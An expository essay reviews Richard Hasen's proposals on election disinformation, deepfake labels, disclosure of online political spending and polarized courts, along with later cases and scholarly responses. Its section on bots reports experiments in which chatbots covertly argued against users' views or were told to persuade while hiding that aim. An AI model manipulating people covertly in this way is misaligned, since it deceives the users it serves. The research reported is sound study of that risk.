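Hasen finds support in several cases. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Court upheld a law requiring lobbyists to disclose some of their activities, which shows that disclosure need not be limited to elections. In *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* (2003), the Court let the government require broadcasters to keep records of requests to air messages on national political issues. *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) is the most useful to him. The Court struck down limits on corporate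 campaign spending but rejected the argument that disclosure laws may cover only express advocacy.

Hasen also cites *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) as upholding disclosure in ballot measure campaigns, which overstates the ruling. The Court struck down a ban on corporate spending in such campaigns and approved of disclosure only in passing.

*Buckley* also poses a difficulty because Hasen wants to use a phrase from the statute in that case, which covered spending "for the purpose of influencing" an election. The Court thought the phrase too vague to apply to independent spenders, so it read it to mean express advocacy. To address this, Hasen would have regulators define election spending by clear factors, such as a message's content and timing. That would reduce the vagueness, but a group could then write its messages to fall just outside the definition.

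Hasen concluded that his proposed law was probably constitutional under existing precedent, but he was less sure about the future. Justices Anthony Kennedy and Antonin Scalia, two conservatives who strongly supported disclosure, had left the Court. Scalia had written that making people stand up publicly for their political acts "fosters civic courage". Justice Clarence Thomas believed in a general right to campaign anonymously. The Court had moved toward that view when it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), but had later mostly abandoned that view. Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito had also warned that online donor lists make harassment easier. Hasen thought Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh might join them, leaving Chief Justice John Roberts in the middle.

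### What courts and Congress have done since

A year after the essay appeared, Roberts wrote the majority opinion in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give its attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3, partly because the state rarely used the lists to start investigations. Roberts held that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored even under exacting scrutiny. The ruling covered all charities, including those with no evidence of threats. This weakens Hasen's argument, because he relied on a harassment exemption to make disclosure laws acceptable.

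*Bonta* did not involve an election, and California's lists were not meant to inform the public. Lower courts have mostly kept upholding laws that require disclosure to voters of who paid for a campaign message. In *Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (2021), the First Circuit upheld a Rhode Island law that requires independent groups to report their larger donors and name the top five in their ads. In *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), the Ninth Circuit refused to block a San Francisco rule that requires some ads to name the donors to a committee's donors. This rule is close to Hasen's demand for disclosure of the ultimate source. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

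The Tenth Circuit ruled the other way in *Wyoming Gun Owners v. Gray* (2023). Wyoming required groups to report contributions that "relate to" an election ad, and the court found that a group with a general fund could not tell which contributions to report. A national law that traced money through several organizations would need a clearer test.

Platforms might object as well. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit blocked a Maryland law that made websites publish information about their political advertisers and keep records for the state. The ruling protected the newspapers that had sued and left open whether Maryland could apply the law to Facebook. Hasen's certification rule would require less of platforms because the spender files the certification, but a platform would still have to turn away customers who did not certify.

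Congress has been the main obstacle to Hasen's proposal so far. It has not passed the proposal, or even the Honest Ads Act, so no court has ruled on Hasen's plan. The House approved the act's main provisions in 2019 and 2021 as part of a larger voting bill, but the Senate did not pass that bill. In December 2022 the Federal Election Commission adopted a rule requiring "paid for by" notices on political ads placed for a fee on other people's websites and apps. For spenders that are not political committees, the rule mainly covers express advocacy. The "Satan" ad could still run without a notice, and a bot could still send private messages without one. Charles pointed out in 2020 that Congress could end the internet's special treatment without help from the courts.

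### Would disclosure help voters?

Tokaji supports the proposal but doubts it would accomplish much. A law that reaches beyond express advocacy will inevitably cover some speech not meant to influence elections, and a narrower definition is easier to evade. He also warns that disclosure can become an excuse for giving up on the larger goals of campaign finance reform. He would add a stricter ban on election spending by foreign governments, including paid online messages that name a candidate.

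Charles questions whether voters would use the information well. He argues that, because of motivated reasoning, disclosure might lead people to judge a message even more by its party. Doing so would have helped in Alabama, where a Republican who saw Democratic donors behind "Dry Alabama" would have been right to distrust it. But if the same donors had paid for an accurate ad about Moore's record, their names might have led her to dismiss that ad too. Charles offers no direct evidence on how often this happens, and Hasen gives little evidence that voters use such information wisely.

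### How persuasive are bots?

Hasen worried about bots that converse with voters, which campaigns were just beginning to try in 2020. Chatbots have since become very good at these conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

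The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and AI beat them by 4.6 points. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, which suggests that the advantage came from the volume of claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

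Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and strangers who get a bot's message about an election may not agree to one.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden influence in more ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation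 moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

If bots reached 5 percent of voters and votes moved as much as these policy views did, a 1-point shift among those voters would change the margin between two candidates by 0.1 points, far less than Jones's lead in Alabama. A 21-point shift would change it by 2.1 points, more than his lead. But opinions of candidates seem harder to change. In an American experiment described by Smithsonian Magazine, a six-minute chat moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Kamala Harris and Harris supporters just over two points toward Trump.

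These results make bots look less dangerous than their skill alone would suggest, at least while few voters choose to talk to them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments. But secret campaigns are hard to study, and the public might never have learned of the Alabama operations without the leaks.

The content of a disclosure also matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI, so the kind of notice California requires made no real difference. But nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, and a label might matter more on a social media account that passes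 for a person. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including those to persuade them and hide that goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

The experiment did not test Hasen's remedy of naming the funder. All the participants knew that "a campaign promoting this policy" was contacting them, but the unlabeled chatbot still persuaded them. A link to a committee with a vague name might therefore do little, even if voters clicked on it.

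## Why does Hasen doubt the courts, and what did he carry into Cheap Speech?

Labels and disclosure would give voters better information, but judges need accurate information too. Hasen's third subject is what happens when Supreme Court justices learn about politics from different sources.

Hasen begins with a 2013 interview in which Justice Antonin Scalia told the journalist Jennifer Senior where he got his news. Scalia read the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Times*. He had dropped the *Washington Post*, whose treatment of conservative issues he called "slanted and often nasty", and he did not read the *New York Times*. He got most of his news from talk radio. Hasen calls this media diet "a sign of things to come."

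### How justices might come to believe different things

Hasen takes much of his explanation from *The Company They Keep*, a 2019 book by the law professor Neal Devins and the political scientist Lawrence Baum. Political scientists had mostly explained the Court with two models. In the attitudinal model, justices vote for the results they prefer. In the strategic model, they also consider how Congress, the president and others might react. Devins and Baum think both models overlook the justices' desire for approval from the people around them, who belong to a small elite.

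Most justices once moved in the same circle of judges, law professors, top lawyers and journalists. That circle leaned left on civil rights and civil liberties, and some conservative justices drifted left with it. People called this the "Greenhouse effect", after Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*.

Conservative justices now have their own circle in the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that supplies them with ideas, law clerks and praise. Liberal justices can still look to the wider legal profession, which is moving further left. When Hasen wrote, Republican presidents had appointed every conservative justice and Democratic presidents every liberal one, which he says had never happened before. He expects fewer justices to change their views over time and more to vote along party lines on high-profile issues, although the justices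 still often agree on technical questions.

He thinks fame makes this worse, because adoring crowds like those Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg drew may make confident justices even surer of themselves.

Hasen also considers where justices get their information. He imagines a conservative justice who keeps hearing about a scourge of voter fraud from Fox News, Breitbart and podcasts at the gym, and a liberal justice who keeps hearing from the *New York Times* and MSNBC that voter fraud is a myth and voter suppression is the real threat. If a state then passes a strict voter identification law, the first justice is likely to see a sensible precaution and the second an attempt to stop opponents from voting, before either has read the briefs. Hasen notes that Virginia Thomas, the wife of Justice Clarence Thomas, had promoted unsupported fraud claims on social media. He writes that this "certainly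 must affect" the justice's view of the facts.

Hasen sees "very little" hope for reasoned decisions under these conditions. His only remedy is to pick the most open-minded judges possible, but he does not explain why a president and Senate who want reliable allies would do so.

Hasen applies his argument about silos to voting rights, and he considers both the labeling law and the disclosure law probably constitutional. His doubts about the future of disclosure concern the Court's changing membership. Charles goes further than the article when he reads Hasen as also saying that the justices, living in a post-truth world, will probably block his reforms.

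### What the evidence supports

Hasen claims that justices seek approval from their own side and that they believe different facts. These claims need different evidence. Party-line votes fit the first, but they fit the attitudinal model equally well, and Hasen concedes that this model will look increasingly right. For the second, he offers Scalia's interview, the example of Virginia Thomas and an imagined pair of justices. None of this shows how common any justice thinks fraud is, or whether a different belief would have changed a vote.

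Two cases illustrate the difficulty. In *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board* (2008), the Court let Indiana enforce a strict photo identification law, although the record contained no evidence that anyone had ever impersonated a voter at the polls there. Justice John Paul Stevens, a leading liberal on the Court, wrote the main opinion. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Court upheld Arizona's limits on collecting other people's ballots, again without evidence that the practice had led to fraud in the state. This time the justices split 6–3 by the party of the president who had appointed them.

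Hasen would have predicted the split in *Brnovich*. But the majority drew a legal conclusion, that a state may act before fraud occurs, and did not say that Arizona had found any. A justice who assumes that fraud is common may find that rule more natural, but so may one who thinks states should run their own elections.

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Dan Kahan and colleagues, including Devins, asked 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public to solve problems in reading statutes. In both groups, people with different cultural values disagreed on issues such as climate change. The public's answers to the legal problems followed the same divisions, but the judges' answers did not. This suggests that judges can agree about a case even when they disagree about the world. It is weaker evidence about Hasen's example, because the problems did not depend on a disputed fact such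 as the rate of voter fraud. The study also did not include Supreme Court justices, who choose many of the cases that have already divided other judges.

### The replies, and the test of 2020

Tokaji shared Hasen's concern but thought courts had an advantage over politicians, because judges must justify their decisions with evidence and reasons. He thought federal courts had generally examined the evidence well in voting cases and had stopped some of the worst restrictions, though plaintiffs did not always win. He said the legal method could not guarantee truth but was a "hedge against the most egregious falsehoods".

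Charles denies that courts are at any special disadvantage. He argues that deepfakes and bots are no harder for the Supreme Court than partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favor one party. That comparison is not very reassuring, because in 2019 the Court decided that federal courts could not rule on partisan gerrymandering. Charles also relies on the long line of cases about campaign lies, but those were free speech cases that judges could decide without settling a disputed fact. His own theory of motivated reasoning arguably supports Hasen's doubts about courts, since judges with strong party ties may be as prone to it as voters.

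The 2020 presidential election tested Tokaji's optimism within months. In *Why State Courts May Be Democracy's Last Line of Defense* (2022), Tokaji recounts that Donald Trump and his allies filed 62 lawsuits challenging the results and won only one, on a minor issue. Eighty-six judges, including judges aligned with each party, rejected their claims. Judge Stephanos Bibas, a Trump appointee, wrote: "Charges require specific allegations and then proof. We have neither here."

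This is good evidence for Tokaji's view, but it does not fully answer Hasen's. The lawsuits alleged fraud in a particular election, and lawyers risked sanctions for unsupported claims. A state defending a voting law can often rely on the mere possibility of fraud, as Indiana and Arizona did, so a justice's existing beliefs can have more influence.

The lawsuits made Hasen more hopeful about courts. In his 2022 book *Cheap Speech: How Disinformation Poisons Our Politics—and How to Cure It*, he writes that courts' "public function as truth-telling bodies can go a long way" against lies about stolen elections. He wants judges to keep calling out bad conduct and the press to report on how courts resisted political pressure, according to the philosopher Walter Horn's review in 3:16 AM, *Richard L. Hasen, Cheap Speech*. Horn is less hopeful and asks why anyone should consider courts completely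 above partisan conflict.

### What the book kept and added

Hasen's draft of *Cheap Speech* warned of possible election violence. Then, on January 6, 2021, Trump supporters attacked the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. In an April 2022 talk that UVA Law (2022) recorded, Hasen said he had to rewrite the entire book because the violence he had feared had happened.

Hasen argued in the talk that the same polarized politics probably would not have led to the attack if people had only had 1950s technology. In the weeks after the election, Trump used Twitter more than 400 times to question or disparage the result, with no editor between him and his followers. Some of them then organized through Facebook groups. Hasen also cited a March 2021 survey in which only 26 percent of Republican voters believed that Joe Biden had won fairly. His claim about the 1950s cannot be tested,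 and it gives technology a larger role than Tokaji did in 2020. But technology did change how quickly a president could reach supporters and how easily they could find one another.

Hasen's *Cheap Speech* (2022) keeps the article's main proposals and adds several others. According to its table of contents, the book devotes 57 pages to legal remedies and another 33 to measures "beyond law".

| Subject | 2020 article | 2022 book |
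|---|---|---|
| Altered audio and video | Large platforms must label it | The same duty, for images of candidates and elected officials |
| Paid online influence | Spenders must reveal themselves and their funders | Kept |
| Lies about when, where or how to vote | The government may ban them | Kept |
| Foreign election spending | A footnote refers to Hasen's earlier work | A tighter ban |
| Microtargeting, or aiming ads with detailed personal data | No proposal | A ban for political ads |
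| Platforms' power | Public pressure, perhaps antitrust law | Both, plus disclosure of algorithm changes that favor candidates |
| Journalism and education | No proposal | Money for local reporting, a quality seal for news, teaching of digital literacy |

The labeling law in *Cheap Speech*, as quoted in Franks (2022), *Who Pays for Cheap Speech?*, covers "political candidates and elected officials". The article's wording had no such limit. The narrower law burdens less speech, but it is harder to defend as an ordinary rule about commercial products because it singles out political subjects.

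Hasen also kept the ban on false election speech narrow. It does not cover claims that an election was rigged or stolen. Lawfare points out that it therefore would not have reached most of the lies behind January 6. Against those lies, Hasen relies on well-run elections, courts and private pressure. He wants the public and platforms' own employees to push companies to act, and he supports platforms removing politicians who encourage violence. But in the UVA Law talk he criticized Twitter for suppressing a *New York Post* story about the laptop of Biden's son Hunter. He thought the company had overreacted to its failures in 2016, and said platforms should lean heavily toward free speech.

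The talk included a newer example of the liar's dividend. When the *Washington Post* published documentary footage that appeared to connect Trump's ally Roger Stone to the events of January 6, Stone called it a deepfake. Most people had heard of deepfakes by then, an advantage Trump did not have in 2017.

### What the book expects from the Supreme Court

According to Lawfare, Hasen finds it hard to predict how the Court would respond to the labeling law he discusses in *Cheap Speech*, but argues that the law could survive even the strictest test. He is also unsure how the Court would treat disclosure laws, and more doubtful that it would uphold a ban on foreign-funded ads that stir up conflict over issues such as immigration. He writes that the Court "could well strike down" such a ban, in a passage that Volokh (2022) quotes in *Should We Regulate Foreign Speech?*. Hasen ends the book by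 asking the Court to adjust how it balances free speech against other interests.

Hasen was blunter in his UVA Law talk, where he said the Court's approach to the First Amendment would probably lead it to decide many cases wrongly. Labels, he said, could violate the rule against compelled speech, and disclosure could fail under *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the 2021 ruling on charities' donor lists. In 2020 he had thought both proposals would probably survive. He attributed his new doubts to legal doctrines, not the justices' news sources.

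Another of the book's arguments creates a further problem for labels. Hasen opposes laws like those in Florida and Texas, which were meant to stop platforms from excluding certain politicians or viewpoints, because he thinks platforms edit what they carry, much as newspapers do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the justices largely agreed, treating a platform's choices about its main feed as protected expression, although the Court sent the cases back without a final ruling. If a platform resembles a newspaper, ordering it to mark a user's video "altered" looks more like telling an editor what to print. Hasen can answer that a label adds a fact without changing what the platform carries, but the comparison weakens his claim that labels are just commercial disclosures.

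### The 2022 symposium

In April 2022 the legal blog Balkinization published six responses to the book, followed by Hasen's reply. Charles made the most basic challenge, arguing that many voters do not want the truth. The other five mostly accepted Hasen's diagnosis but questioned whether his remedies were wise or sufficient.

Volokh, who had coined the term "cheap speech", had few objections to many of the proposals but opposed tighter limits on foreigners' speech. He argued that Americans have a right to hear from foreigners. He cited *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court struck down restrictions on mailed foreign propaganda. A later decision, *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, upheld a ban on most foreigners' campaign donations and express advocacy, but left open whether Congress could restrict their speech about issues.

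Volokh imagined that Kamala Harris was running against Trump in 2024 and that a Slovenian student offered her campaign some research showing Trump had harassed a beauty contestant. Hasen views opposition research from a foreigner as an illegal contribution. Volokh wrote that, under this view, accepting the research would be a crime, even though voters might find it useful. He also doubted that courts could protect the foreign press while restricting other foreign speakers, because they would have to decide who counts as the press. And he asked what principle would let Americans comment on foreign elections but bar foreigners from commenting on American ones.

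Hasen called Volokh's attitude "almost blasé". He answered that *Bluman* recognized a compelling interest in self-government, and that Volokh was looking for loopholes and would let foreign governments interfere in American elections. But Volokh's example was a student, not a government, and Tokaji had suggested a better answer in 2020 by proposing stricter limits for foreign governments and their agents than for foreign individuals. That would cover the Russian operation of 2016 and leave the student alone, though enforcing it would require finding out who was secretly working for a government.

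**The platforms' business model.** Cohen (2022), in *A Systems Approach to Cheap Speech*, argues that removing bad posts does not address the cause. Platforms earn money by holding people's attention, so their software promotes posts that provoke reactions such as outrage. Their ad auctions also give better placement to ads that people engage with and share. Limits on microtargeting would not change this, and disinformation campaigns could often avoid them because many of their messages are not legally political ads and some are not ads at all. Privacy rules usually allow campaigns to target people who have consented, and campaigns can also place ads next to particular content without using personal data.

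Cohen wants platforms to slow the spread of viral posts and reveal how their systems promote content. Hasen agreed that more disclosure was needed but thought the companies' political power made it unlikely, and he suggested that antitrust law might be necessary. Her argument also shows a limit of his own disclosure law, because the makers of a cheap post that users spread for free may never spend enough to have to report anything.

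Franks cites a 2019 report that found 96 percent of deepfake videos were pornographic and all of those depicted women. She mentions Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whom abusers put in a pornographic deepfake after she criticized the authorities. Franks argues that laws addressing only political deepfakes imply that sexual harm matters less, even though such abuse drives women out of public life. A label would do little for Ayyub because the video humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

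Franks would also narrow platforms' immunity under Section 230, since companies have little reason to give up profitable practices voluntarily. Jeff Kosseff, who reviewed the book for Lawfare, takes the opposite view, arguing that the First Amendment would still protect much misinformation and that platforms would probably remove more content without Section 230. His argument is stronger for political lies than for sexual deepfakes, which have less claim to constitutional protection.

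Hasen accepted Franks's criticism as fair, explaining that he had limited the book to elections. Congress acted on her concern before his. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and it requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

In her Balkinization post, Yasmin Dawood, a law professor at the University of Toronto, focuses on institutions that once stood between politicians and voters, such as political parties. Parties used to screen out extreme candidates, but candidates can now reach supporters directly. Hasen gave the example of Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene in the UVA Law talk. He said that 30 years earlier she would have had to moderate her views to win over party leaders, whereas now she can ask followers online for $5 each. Dawood wonders whether the word "cure" in the book's subtitle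 is too ambitious, and suggests that preventing the worst effects may be a more realistic goal. Hasen largely agreed. Both wanted stronger institutions, but he admitted that nobody knew quite how to restore them.

Tokaji wrote again about the role of judges, but with less faith in the federal courts than he had shown two years earlier. He feared that a state legislature might use false fraud claims to overturn a presidential election, either by appointing its own electors afterward or by making itself the final judge of the result. State courts could stop this by enforcing state constitutions. He hoped only for "noninterference" from the Supreme Court. He worried that it might adopt the "independent state legislature" theory, which in its strongest form would free legislatures from state courts and state constitutions when they regulate federal elections.

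Hasen found this change of mind alarming. Many state judges win their seats in partisan elections, and state courts have not always protected democracy. He wrote that if state courts were the last line of defense, "we are in even more trouble than I thought."

Some of what Tokaji feared has since become less likely. In December 2022 Congress repealed a provision that let legislatures appoint electors after a "failed" election. In *Moore v. Harper* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the strongest form of the independent state legislature theory by 6–3, with three Republican appointees joining the three Democratic ones. The case concerned congressional elections, and the Court kept some power to overrule state judges who go too far. But the justices did not divide along the party lines Hasen had expected, even on a question that could decide who holds power.
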